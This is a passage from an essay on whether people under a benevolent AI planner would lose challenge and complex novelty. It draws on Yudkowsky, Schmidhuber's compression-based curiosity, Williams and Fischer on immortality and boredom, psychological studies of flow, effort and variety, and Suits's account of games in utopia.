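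All of this depends on the guess that the number of interesting problems grows like N², and Yudkowsky gives no argument for it. The size of 2^N doesn't support the guess, because a huge number of problems might contain only a small, fixed number of lessons. If there were only ten thousand ideas as deep as parity, minds above a certain size could learn them all, however many puzzles they could still write down. The comparison also implies that a mind of fixed size has a finite supply of interesting problems, so anyone who never wanted to run out would eventually have to become more intelligent.

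He considers how novelty might run out. People would collect the deep insights first, then the shallow ones, until the only thrill left was finding out that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He answers that any list of the deep insights found so far must be finite, so its being finite doesn't show that it's complete. That's true, but it leaves open whether there are more to find.

For something stronger, he turns to a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. A machine's size is the number of "states" in its table. Some machines eventually stop, and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver number for a given size is the most steps that a machine of that size can take before stopping, if it uses two symbols and starts on a blank tape. The first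 four numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

No single procedure can compute all of them. If one could, we could test whether any machine ever stops by computing the number for its size and running the machine for that long. If it were still running after that, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that new machines keep showing new kinds of behaviour, and that there may therefore be an endless sequence of deep insights that don't reduce to earlier ones. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

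When he wrote, the fifth number was only believed to be 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that this is correct. An online group, made up mostly of students and software engineers, completed the proof in 2024, with a computer checking every step. The proof offers a rare chance to see how often a new machine brings a new idea, because it had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. One method, which runs a machine for a while and looks for a loop, dealt with almost 97 per cent of them, and a second general method left only 6,837. Just 13 machines, about one in fourteen million, needed proofs of their own, so nearly all the others brought no new idea.

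The thirteen machines still support Yudkowsky's argument. Simpler methods were enough for every four-state machine, without individual proofs, so going from four states to five did demand new ideas. One of the thirteen settles into a loop only after more than 10^51 steps. The group has also found a six-state machine, called Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a sequence of whole numbers generated by a simple rule. Antihydra runs for ever if the odd numbers in the sequence never outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This condition almost certainly holds, but nobody knows how to prove it.

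Turing's result guarantees that mathematicians will always need new methods. If some fixed set of methods could determine whether each machine halts, a computer could apply them one after another and do what Turing proved impossible. Even the usual axioms of set theory can't establish the Busy Beaver number for 748 states. But the result doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to find the next method. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly in fun, that nobody will ever prove the sixth number. Radó called the fourth hopeless in 1963, and another researcher predicted in 1990 that nobody would prove the fifth, but both were later proved. People learn from problems that are hard but solvable, so if the problems jump from solved to impossible, they supply no novelty. Yudkowsky also admits that an eternity with slightly larger Turing machines may not sound like much of an adventure. So the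 analogy shows that there will always be something left to find out, but it leaves open whether people could find it out or would care.

### Measuring novelty in bits

Schmidhuber proposes a measure that separates complex novelty from mere variety. He imagines a learner that keeps a record of everything it has observed and tries to store the record in as few bits as possible. Finding a regularity makes the record shorter, because a rule takes less space than all its instances. Newton's law of gravity did this for a great many observations of falling apples. Experience is interesting, on this theory, while the learner is still finding regularities in it that it didn't know. The reward for an improvement is the number of bits saved:

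reward = bits the old model needs for the record − bits the improved model needs for the same record

Suppose a learner sees 1,000 bits that go 010101 and so on, and at first stores them all. Then it notices the pattern and stores the instruction "write 01 five hundred times", which might take 30 bits, saving 970. Now the same 1,000 bits arrive again. The record is 2,000 bits long, but the old model already has the rule and needs perhaps one more bit for the larger number of repetitions. An improved model can do no better, so the reward is zero. The saving from 2,000 bits to 31 doesn't count, because it comes from a rule the learner already knew.

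Another learner starts with 1,000 random bits. A string like this almost never has a description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than 1,000-bit strings. Fewer than one such string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits. However hard the learner tries, it still needs about 1,000 bits to describe the string at the end.

| What the learner sees | Old model needs | Improved model needs | Bits saved |
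| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 repeating bits | 1,000 | about 30 | about 970 |
| The same bits again, making 2,000 | about 31 | about 31 | 0 |
| 1,000 random bits | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |

By the standard measure in information theory, a random string has the most information, because each bit is a surprise. Schmidhuber thinks this is the wrong notion of surprise for explaining curiosity. A robot soon runs out of things to learn in a dark room, and also in front of a screen of white noise. His first design, in 1990, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors. The next year he pointed out that such an agent would seek out noise, where its errors never shrink, and he began rewarding improvement in its predictions instead. A planner that tried to keep people interested by constantly surprising them would repeat the mistake in the 1990 design.

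The measure fits Yudkowsky's examples. Leg 162,329 saves almost nothing, and the second cube saves less than the first. The measure also makes novelty depend on the learner. The digits of pi look random to someone who only counts how often each digit comes up, but a short program generates all of them, so one person can discover a pattern in what another sees as noise.

Bits saved are a less good measure of depth. If the repeating string were a million bits long, the same simple rule would save almost a million bits and be no more interesting. Yudkowsky calls an insight deep because it applies to many problems, and bits saved will track this only if the record contains many different problems. A planner could also cheat by erasing a woman's memory of the Rubik's Cube every night, so that she discovered parity again every morning and earned the full reward each time. After a thousand days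 she would have learned one thing, and most people would think she had been deprived of 999 others. So complex novelty should count only learning that adds up over a life.

Schmidhuber meant to explain what people find interesting, which doesn't settle whether what interests them is good for them. In 2008 he was still proposing experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions improve fastest. Only psychological studies of varied experience can show how much novelty adds to happiness.

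### Singing and silence

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of things to live for, because a person's character limits what can interest them. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) sets out his argument and rejects it. Williams's example comes from a Karel Čapek play in which a court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. She has stayed the same age for three hundred years, and she is bored and cold. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought she was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

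Williams's explanation relies on what he called categorical desires. A person may want food and painkillers for as long as she is alive without wanting to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to write a great novel, gives her a reason to go on living. He held that an endless life would use up every such desire a person could have.

Makropulos has lived about as long as citizens of the Culture do before most of them choose to die. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it implausible that everyone would lose interest after three centuries, and they quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who observes that some people seem to find almost everything interesting. Williams is therefore right, at best, about certain characters. Burley (2009) reports that Williams also required boredom to be unthinkable in an endless life, and that John Martin Fischer thought this too strict, since nobody asks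 so much of an ordinary life.

Fischer's best-known reply is that some pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, are repeatable. They come back as strong as before if a person spaces them out. Other pleasures exhaust themselves, and she doesn't want them again after having them once or twice. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also cite Corliss Lamont's remark that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

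They describe someone who lives comfortably for ever, with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month. They concede that this life lacks love, friendship and achievement, but argue that the person still has a reason to prefer it to dying. That is enough to answer Williams, whose argument requires that there be no such reason. It also weakens the claim that no life is worth having without novelty. But someone who thinks complex novelty is one good among several can agree that the person should go on living, and add that he would be better off if he sometimes learned something.

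Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think new projects would keep turning up, because writers keep producing new novels and viruses keep producing new diseases for people to cure. They suspect that Williams and others instead imagine life as a library with a large but fixed number of books, which an immortal would eventually finish. Diseases are a poor example for people under an AI planner, which would presumably cure them first. Novels are a better example, although the philosopher Shelly Kagan would say that novelty can become boring even when the items are new. He suggests that after a million years of mathematics, a person would meet a problem she hasn't solved before and not care.

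Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that Kagan treats a painting or a friend as a source of information that somebody can finish extracting. It would be odd to say that you had had many friends and had got everything you could out of them. This seems right, and it limits the importance of complex novelty, because an old friendship can be worth having even in a week when neither friend learns anything from it. Kagan is more convincing about fundamental truths. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin concede that the library might be a fair picture of those if physics turns out to have a final theory, but they argue that applying the theory to practical problems would still be interesting. An AI planner would make that interest harder to rely on as well.

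Another of Williams's arguments bears on Yudkowsky's growing mind. A person could escape boredom by acquiring new desires, but Williams doubted that she would still be the same person if she replaced all her deepest ones. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin don't think identity requires such a stable set of desires. Ordinary life supports their view, since few people at fifty want what they wanted at five. Still, someone who has to change that much to keep learning might reasonably prefer to stay as she is and learn less.

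None of these people needs an infinite supply of novelty. Someone immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate that such a person would live for 5,775 years on average. The two use this estimate to answer a different worry, that people with unlimited time would never get round to anything. A planner that prevented accidents would weaken this answer, and it would then matter more whether novelty can run out.

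### Why not just remove boredom?

Peer suggests a much easier solution. A planner could alter people so that they don't eventually get bored, and then it wouldn't matter how many problems are left.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Deep Utopia* (2024) by separating boredom from a lack of interestingness. Boredom is a feeling, and advanced technology could abolish it. Interestingness belongs to what a person is doing, so someone might be fascinated forever by something objectively dull. Bostrom also points out that people make some of their biggest discoveries as infants, when they find out that there is a world with objects and other people in it. Hardly anything an adult learns compares with this, so adults already live with much less novelty than they once had. Few think this has ruined their lives, and novelty could probably decline somewhat further without disaster.

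Yudkowsky values boredom more highly. *In Praise of Boredom* ranks it with sympathy and consciousness among the few human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future. He thinks people ought to get bored with repetition that lies between two extremes. At one extreme is breathing, which is unavoidable and supports everything else. At the other is thinking, which is so general that it takes endless different forms, and someone who got tired of changing her mind in response to evidence would be in serious trouble. An example of the repetition that ought to bore people is playing the same level of a video game forever, with the pixels a slightly different colour each time.

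A sceptic can say that boredom evolved to make people explore, and that a better mind would explore without it. Yudkowsky agrees about the origin, but argues that evolution left people wanting novelty for its own sake, just as they still want sex when they use birth control. He imagines, by contrast, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would look for better methods while the search was worthwhile, then use the best one repeatedly without getting bored. Aliens who didn't want novelty for its own sake might spend their whole civilisation playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever found, while unconscious machines looked for a better one.

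The example shows that intelligent beings needn't care about novelty, but not that the aliens are missing anything, and by their own standards they aren't. Yudkowsky's argument works best for someone who already wants to keep learning. Removing her boredom would only stop her from noticing that she had run out of what she wanted. A hedonist will reply that the unpleasant feeling was the whole problem.

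Several readers doubted that most people want what Yudkowsky wants. One wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they like a new car or a promotion for the status. Another described people who can play Mario Kart thousands of times, and thought it would be a waste to give them ever more complicated games. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this by saying that he was describing how boredom should work in the long run, and probably not how it works now. But then he can't base his argument on what people already value, and someone who is happy to keep bowling might not lose much if they could no longer get bored with it.

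There is a reason to keep boredom even if novelty isn't valuable for its own sake. One commenter described boredom as, in effect, how we notice all the goals that our present activity does nothing for. Someone who couldn't feel it might happily keep carving table legs while neglecting everything else she cared about, and a desire theorist can object to that as much as Yudkowsky does. Peer had once been interested in the other inhabitants of his world, but he had lost that interest by the time he took up carving table legs.

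## What psychology has found about effort, challenge and new experience

The readers who argued with Yudkowsky about Mario Kart were guessing at what people enjoy, but psychologists have measured some of it. Most of the evidence is about enjoyment. Enjoying something is different from saying you want it and from needing it, and a study of one can't settle questions about the others. "Needing" something here means doing badly without it, whether or not you know why.

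### Flow

In the 1970s, the Hungarian-American psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players and others who put great effort into activities that paid them little or nothing. He called the state they described flow. Someone in flow concentrates completely, stops thinking about herself, feels in control and finds the activity rewarding in itself. He thought people entered flow when the challenge of a task matched their skill, but became anxious when it was too hard and bored when it was too easy. Under the first version of his theory, even a trivial task could produce flow in someone with very little skill, so later versions required both challenge and skill to be high.

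He then gave people pagers that went off at random moments, and asked them to write down what they were doing and how they felt. In 1989 he and Judith LeFevre published the results for 78 American workers over one week. The workers rated both challenge and skill above their own averages in more than half of the moments at work, but in fewer than a fifth of the moments of leisure. They generally felt better when both ratings were above average, yet they were more likely to wish they were doing something else at work than during leisure. A planner that followed people's wishes would therefore give them more leisure, even if something like a job might put them in a better mood. The sample was small, and above-average ratings for both challenge and skill don't necessarily mean that someone was deeply absorbed.

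In *The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow*, Fong and colleagues (2015) pooled 28 studies and found a moderate correlation between flow and a match of challenge with skill, and a weaker one between that match and wanting to do the activity for its own sake. Part of the first correlation may come from how flow is defined. According to *Applications of flow to work*, some researchers define flow simply as absorption, while others list nine components, including the balance between challenge and skill. If a questionnaire uses the nine components, balance will correlate with flow partly because it is counted as part of flow. Flow could also make the match seem better than it was, since people who are absorbed in a task may judge afterwards that it suited them.

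### Nearly two million votes on video games

Video games provide better evidence, because people play them for fun and can stop whenever they like. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) analysed nearly 1.8 million votes on about 262,000 levels that players had built for one another in three games: Robozzle, a puzzle game about writing small programs; Trackmania, a racing game; and Super Mario Maker, a game of running and jumping. If fun is progress in learning, as Schmidhuber thinks, people should like levels of middling difficulty best, because very easy and hopelessly hard ones teach them little.

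They did in all three games, but the measurements aren't equally good. In Robozzle the players rated the difficulty themselves, and someone may call a level moderately hard because they enjoyed it. In Trackmania the level's creator chose one of four difficulty labels, from Beginner to Lunatic. The researchers counted the awards each level received, which presumably also depend on how many people tried it.

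Super Mario Maker gives the cleanest test. Brändle and colleagues measured a level's difficulty by the share of its players who never finished it, based on more than 32 million attempts, and measured liking by the share who gave it a star. The curve fitted less well here. The coefficient for its bend was −0.002, compared with −0.04 in Robozzle, though the comparison is rough because the two games record liking differently. Among the easier levels, players preferred the easiest. They also preferred levels that were about as hard as the label led them to expect. Brändle and colleagues suspect that people like winning as well as learning.

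They followed this up with two experiments. In the first, 98 people guessed which number a virtual machine would produce next. Some machines produced almost the same number every time, and others were close to random. Pay didn't depend on how well people guessed, and after three guesses they could move on to a new machine. People stayed longest with machines whose numbers varied somewhat. In the second, 44 people uncovered numbers on a grid. They stayed longest with fairly smooth grids, in which each number was a good guide to those next to it. They also stayed longer when the numbers were high, although they got nothing for the points.

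The grid experiment supports the learning theory less well than it first appears to. A simulated learner quickly mastered the kind of grid people liked best and kept learning for longer from rougher ones, so people preferred easier grids than the theory predicts. The evidence that people lose interest when a grid is too smooth comes from a single condition. The time someone spends on a task is also an imperfect sign of enjoyment, because people sometimes persist out of stubbornness.

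Brändle and colleagues cite another experiment that tried to separate difficulty from learning. The researchers made a game adjust itself so that players learned very little, and found no relation between enjoyment and how well the difficulty matched the players' skill. A null result can have many causes, but if this one holds up, much of what people enjoy in high challenge is really complex novelty. They would then soon lose interest in a hard task that had stopped teaching them anything.

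The votes are good evidence that many people enjoy a moderate challenge when nothing is at stake. But because all the voters had already chosen to play these games, the votes can't be used to draw conclusions about people who would rather watch television.

### The difficulty that teaches fastest

If people enjoy learning, it helps to know how hard a task should be to teach them quickly. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) derived an exact answer for one simple kind of learner.

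Suppose someone watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether they drift left or right. Let Δ be the true strength of the drift, so that a larger Δ means an easier trial. She perceives Δ plus some random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Her skill β is 1/σ, so practice that reduces the noise raises β. She answers wrongly when the noise pushes her impression past zero to the other side, and the probability of this is

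error rate = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x.

The learner improves in small steps, each of which adjusts her in whatever direction would reduce her errors most. How much she gains from a trial depends on how far a little more skill would lower the error rate at that level of difficulty. Differentiating with respect to β and changing the sign gives

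gain = Δφ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. When the trial is very easy, φ(βΔ) is close to zero, because she would have been right anyway. When it is nearly impossible, Δ is close to zero, and slightly more skill would hardly help. The best difficulty lies in between, where the derivative of the gain with respect to Δ is zero:

φ(βΔ)(1 − β²Δ²) = 0

This requires βΔ = 1. The error rate is then Φ(−1), or about 15.9 per cent, so she learns fastest when she gets roughly 84 per cent of the trials right, which the researchers call 85. The best error rate stays the same as she improves, because the error rate depends only on the product of β and Δ. The trials therefore have to get harder to keep her error rate at that level.

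The formula also gives the cost of missing the best difficulty, for a learner at a given level of skill:

| βΔ | Error rate | Speed of learning, compared with the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 73% |
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

A learner who makes twice as many errors as is best for learning still learns at nearly three-quarters of the maximum speed, so a teacher doesn't need to set the difficulty very precisely.

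Wilson and colleagues checked the rule on three computer models, including a network that classified handwritten digits and a model of how monkeys learn the dot task, but not on people. The number also depends on the kind of noise assumed, and for other kinds the best accuracy is 82 or 75 per cent. A learner with perfect memory who weighed all the evidence correctly would learn equally well from the same examples in any order. The rule covers choices between two answers, where guessing is right half the time, and nobody has derived it for open-ended tasks such as writing a poem.

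The rule is about the speed of learning, not enjoyment, so it gives no reason to think that people are happiest when they fail one time in six. Wilson and colleagues suggest that flow might peak at the same difficulty, but they leave that for others to test.

### Does effort feel bad?

The biggest study of how mental effort feels suggests that people dislike it. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, pooled results for 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including surgeons, fighter pilots and many students. After each task, participants used a NASA workload questionnaire to rate how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt, meaning how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed. On scales of about 100 points, each extra point of effort typically went with 0.85 extra points of frustration.

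The researchers tested fifteen conditions that might weaken this link. Only geography made a significant difference, with a weaker but still clear link in studies done in Asia. Effort was about as unpleasant in varied tasks as in repetitive ones, and about as unpleasant in tasks with something at stake as in tasks without. The finding about stakes is only weak evidence against the idea that consequence makes effort welcome, because just 22 of the 358 tasks had a real outcome, such as an operation on a real patient, and the analysis grouped them with 148 simulations and training exercises.

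There are other reasons for caution. The analysis compares the averages of whole groups, so it doesn't show that a particular person feels worse whenever she tries harder. Nobody varied the effort experimentally, and people may have concluded that they had worked hard because they felt frustrated. Average frustration was only about 35 out of 100. Neither item measured enjoyment, so the study couldn't have detected a task that was both frustrating and fun, as a hard crossword can be.

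Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, add two objections. They argue that the effort item measures how difficult a task was, not how intensely people were thinking. They also point out that it is unclear whether any of the tasks involved thinking that people had started of their own accord, and theories of intrinsic motivation predict that this kind of effort goes with less bad feeling. David and colleagues had tried to answer the second point in advance. They reasoned that if inner motivation made effort pleasant, tasks that gave people more freedom should have been less unpleasant, and they weren't. This reply is not very convincing, because one of their examples of a task with a lot of freedom is a driving simulator in which people could pick their own route, which is very different from deciding to spend the evening on a chess problem.

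David and colleagues ask why millions of people play chess if effort is unpleasant. They think people play despite the effort, because the rewards, including the feeling of mastery, outweigh it. Bijleveld told Radboud University that generative AI could spare people a lot of annoying thought without making their lives more enjoyable, because results that took less effort would be less rewarding. On this view, effort is unpleasant, as the sceptic claims, but people have to make it to get the reward. If so, even a hedonist planner would have some reason to leave people hard tasks.

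People avoid effort, but they also value some things more because of the effort involved. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called this the effort paradox in a 2018 review. The best-known example is the IKEA effect, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely published in 2012. In one experiment with 52 people, those who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents to keep it, while those given an identical box ready-made bid 48 cents. In another, people valued their own clumsy origami at 23 cents, while others would pay only 5 cents for it. The effect seemed to depend on finishing, since people who had to stop before the last steps bid much less.

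These small experiments used cheap objects and measured how much people valued the box, not whether they had enjoyed building it. David and colleagues suggest that people may justify unpleasant work afterwards by deciding that the result must have been worth it. The importance of finishing fits Hurka and Hirji's view that success matters as well as effort, but it is equally possible that people just don't want a half-built box.

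People may also learn to like effort through experience. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which rats ran up and down an alley for a reward. Rats that had to run it five times for each reward later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had to run it only once. Each group had only five rats, so this experiment alone proves little, but more recent experiments with people suggest the same. Someone who grew up in the Culture, where asking a Mind always works, might dislike effort because it had never been rewarded, and her dislike would be poor evidence about what she could have come to enjoy.

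### Who wants a life full of new experience?

To study novelty in daily life, Aaron Heller and colleagues tracked 132 people in New York and Miami by GPS for about three to four months and regularly asked them by phone how they felt. They reported in 2020 that people felt better on days when their movements were more varied. The link was stronger in people whose brain scans showed closer coordination between the hippocampus and the striatum, regions involved in memory and reward.

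The study compares the same people on different days, so the result doesn't just reflect cheerful people going out more. But a good mood on a given day might still lead people to go out, as might weekends or money. The study measures variety by roaming entropy, which is high when someone spreads their time evenly over many places. A courier who made the same forty stops every day would score high without learning anything new, so the result concerns variety more than complex novelty.

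In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate define such a life as one with a variety of interesting and perspective-changing experiences, and contrast it with a happy life and a meaningful one. An experience can change someone's perspective, and so teach her something, without being pleasant. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) asked 158 people in one study and 435 in another about their emotions and their lives. In both studies, grief was among the emotions that best distinguished people with rich lives, while happiness and satisfaction distinguished people with happy ones. These are correlations between people's own answers, but they suggest that a rich life isn't just a more exciting kind of happy life.

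In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked 3,728 people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. Quartz reported that 17 per cent chose the rich life in Germany, 16 per cent in each of Japan, Korea and India, and 7 per cent in Singapore. The shares in the United States, Norway, Portugal and Angola fell between those extremes. According to Scientific American, between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent chose the happy life across the countries, and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent chose the meaningful one.

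Most people, then, would give up richness before happiness. They may still value richness, just as a person who would rather lose her sight than her life still values her sight. The choice was also hypothetical, and people who choose an interesting life on a survey may not want the grief that comes with it. Oishi and colleagues also asked Americans to imagine undoing their biggest regret. According to Guideposts' *What Is Happiness to You?*, more than a quarter thought their lives would have been psychologically richer. Regret may be a better guide than a choice between three descriptions, because people are thinking about something they actually missed.

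Experience can change how psychologically rich people think their lives are. Students who spent a term abroad ended it with higher richness scores than similar students who stayed at home, and The Psychologist reported that their scores for happiness and meaning did not change. The students had chosen whether to go, and it is unsurprising that they found a term in another country varied. But the lack of change in happiness counts against the most modest claim for novelty, that it causes happiness. Either the students gained something other than happiness or, as a hedonist would say, they gained nothing that matters.

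### Life without necessity

None of these studies shows what happens to people whose effort is no longer needed. The classic study of that comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues went there in 1931 and found about three-quarters of its 478 families living on unemployment relief. Although the villagers had more free time, they did less with it. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men walked slowly, often stopped in the street, and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run, and their days remained more structured.

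This may not show what life under an AI planner would be like, because the villagers were also very poor, and their mood followed their money. Among families the researchers sorted by state of mind, those they called unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult (counting children as fractions), compared with 30 for the resigned, 25 for those in despair and 19 for the apathetic. The study had no comparison village where people lost their work but kept their wages. Much of the lost work was also repetitive mill labour, which can't have supplied much high challenge or complex novelty. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose, a social position and regular activity, but a person could have all five without doing anything difficult.

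Lottery winners are the opposite case, because they gain money without losing their position. In a 2020 study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed about 3,400 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared people who had the same chance of winning, so luck decided who got the money. This makes their design much stronger than the one in Marienthal. Winners were more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000, and the effect didn't fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

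These results count against the idea that ease ruins people, but we can learn little from them about life without challenge, because most of the winners kept working. In an earlier study of Swedish lotteries, Cesarini, Lindqvist and two colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won 100,000 dollars earned roughly 1,000 dollars a year less.

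Retirement helps to separate status from the rest. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a large German survey that interviews the same people every year. In a paper of 2014, they found that people who had been unemployed became clearly more satisfied when they reached retirement, while people who retired from a job changed little on average. A jobless man who retires gets no new challenges. What changes is that nobody expects him to work any more. Much of what makes unemployment painful therefore seems to be the shame of failing to do what others do, and in a world where nobody had a job that shame might disappear. (These were people near the end of their working lives, though, and a twenty-year-old might feel differently about never starting.)

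| Situation | Income | Status | Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployed in Marienthal | Mostly lost | Lost | Lost, though the work was often routine |
| Swedish lottery winners | Increased | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Germans retiring from unemployment | Much the same | Regained | Much the same |
| People under an AI planner | Secure | Unknown | Possibly lost |

No group in the first three rows lost challenge while keeping income and status, as people might under a planner. Well-off retirees come closest, but they can look back on work that was needed, and other people still run the world around them.

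### How much of the claim survives

The evidence partly supports the modest version of the claim, that challenge and novelty cause happiness. People enjoy a moderate challenge in something they have chosen, especially while they are learning from it and often succeeding, and they feel better on days with more variety. But the evidence covers only minutes in a game or months of ordinary life, and the effort itself may be unpleasant throughout. It also doesn't rule out that a planner could produce as much happiness in an easier way.

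These data can't establish the stronger claim that challenge and novelty are good in themselves. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could accept all these findings and still disagree about Nozick's experience machine. The surveys are more useful to desire theorists, because a minority in every country surveyed say they would choose a psychologically rich life over a happy one. A planner that gave those people happy lives instead of rich ones would be overriding their choice.

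Psychologists have found no support for the claim that no life is good without challenge and novelty. If people needed these goods as they need vitamins, those with money, friends and respect but nothing difficult to do should get visibly worse over the years, but no study here has followed such people. The Marienthal study would look like the best evidence for such a need if the unemployed people in it had not also been poor. A proper test would compare secure, respected people who have demanding things to do with others who don't, over decades and preferably without letting them choose their group.

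## Whether games can replace tasks that matter

If people do need hard things to do, they can make some up. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but they choose to hit it there with clubs from several hundred yards away. People could still play golf and other games in a world run by AI, and some philosophers think such activities could be enough for a good life.

Bernard Suits was one of them, at least some of the time. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a comic dialogue whose main character is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits's short definition of a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His longer definition has four parts, which The Marginalian (2026) lists as the goal, the means of reaching it, the rules, and the "lusory attitude", from the Latin word for playing.

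In Hurka and Tasioulas, Hurka applies the definition to golf. The goal is to get a ball into a hole in the ground. Someone who has never heard of golf can understand that goal and achieve it by hand, whereas breaking par is a goal that exists only within the game. The permitted means are to hit the ball with clubs and play it from wherever it lands. The rules forbid easier means, such as carrying the ball down the fairway, though golfers still try to be as efficient as the rules allow by taking few strokes. As for the attitude, golfers accept the rules willingly, because without them there would be no golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine.

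Some people take part in a game without quite playing it. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes Suits's list of them: triflers follow the rules but ignore the goal, cheats want the goal but ignore the rules, and spoilsports care about neither. Burke (2021), in *'A vision of paradise lost'*, admits that Suits would call him a trifler. He has played about 400 rounds of golf with the same friends over twenty years, and they have never kept score, which leaves them free to try shots that a careful player would avoid. They evidently get a lot out of golf without caring who wins.

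### Suits's utopia and how it ends

Suits wanted to show that the grasshopper was right and the ant was wrong. In a passage that Burke quotes, the Grasshopper says that work is self-defeating. A prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only to get something better, such as survival, and wants to make as few of these sacrifices as possible, ideally none. So the ant is working towards a world in which nobody has to work, where the grasshopper's way of life would be the sensible one.

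Suits then imagines that world. Telepathically controlled machines supply everything people want. Nobody can do good works, because nobody needs help. Scientists have already found all the answers. Even art has lost its subject, which Suits thought was people's hopes and frustrations. One resident gets tired of lounging about and decides to build houses. He could have a house instantly by thinking of one, but he prefers carpentry because it takes skill. Another wants to do science, so he refuses to look up the answers. Both give up an easier method for the sake of the activity, so both are playing games. Suits concludes that games are what everyone would do in utopia, and are therefore the ideal of human existence.

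Suits's definition of a game covers nearly any effort that someone makes when an easier way is available, so his utopians could cook, build boats or prove theorems as well as play golf and chess. But he hasn't shown that only games would remain. Two friends talking on a long walk are not overcoming unnecessary obstacles, and neither is someone listening to a symphony. Hurka accepts the definition but denies that games are the supreme good, because he thinks many other activities and states are about as valuable.

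The carpenter may not be playing a game either. Carpentry is a game if all he wants is a house, because telepathy would get him one more efficiently. But if he wants a house he has built himself, carpentry is the only way to get it.

Suits had doubts about his own utopia, which Mitchell describes as a future that "collapses in on itself almost as soon as it is imagined". Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. They come to see the machines as enemies of humanity and ban them. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital work, and games go back to being a way to pass the time.

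A story can't show how real people would behave, but this one illustrates what games might fail to provide. Carpentry challenged the utopians, and they could have had as much novelty as they liked, but they had no reason to think that anyone needed the house. At first they falsely believed that someone did. Banning the machines made the belief true, since people without machines need carpenters. But the ban made their work matter again by making everyone poorer, which is terrible for anyone who then falls ill or goes hungry.

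### The best case for play

Hurka thinks games can have two kinds of value. The first comes from difficulty, which he takes to be good in itself. Only good games have this value. Rock, paper, scissors lacks it because, although the rules forbid the easy way to win (waiting to see the other player's throw), the game still isn't hard by any absolute standard. The second comes from the player's attitude. In utopia nobody would need to play golf for money, so people would accept its rules because they make it hard. Hurka counts it as a further good to choose something good for the feature that makes it good. A professional who cares only about the prize money is still playing golf and gets the value of its difficulty, but not this second value.

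It doesn't matter outside the game whether a golf ball is in a hole, so any value in golf must come from the playing. Hurka, in the New Statesman (2019), therefore calls success in games the purest illustration of achievement, and contrasts it with achievements like curing a disease, where the goal is important anyway. But a researcher who finds a cure has both the difficult process and the cure, so games can be good in themselves and still be a poor substitute for work like hers. Hurka's theory supports this, since it gives more value to goals that extend over more time and more people, and most games end within a day.

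In his reply to Hurka (Hurka and Tasioulas), John Tasioulas argues that the main good in a game is play, not achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, which criticises both of them, Tasioulas thinks an achievement in a game has value only because something else about playing the game, typically play itself, is worthwhile. If he is right, a planner who wanted to give people good games should worry less about difficulty and more about whether people are really playing.

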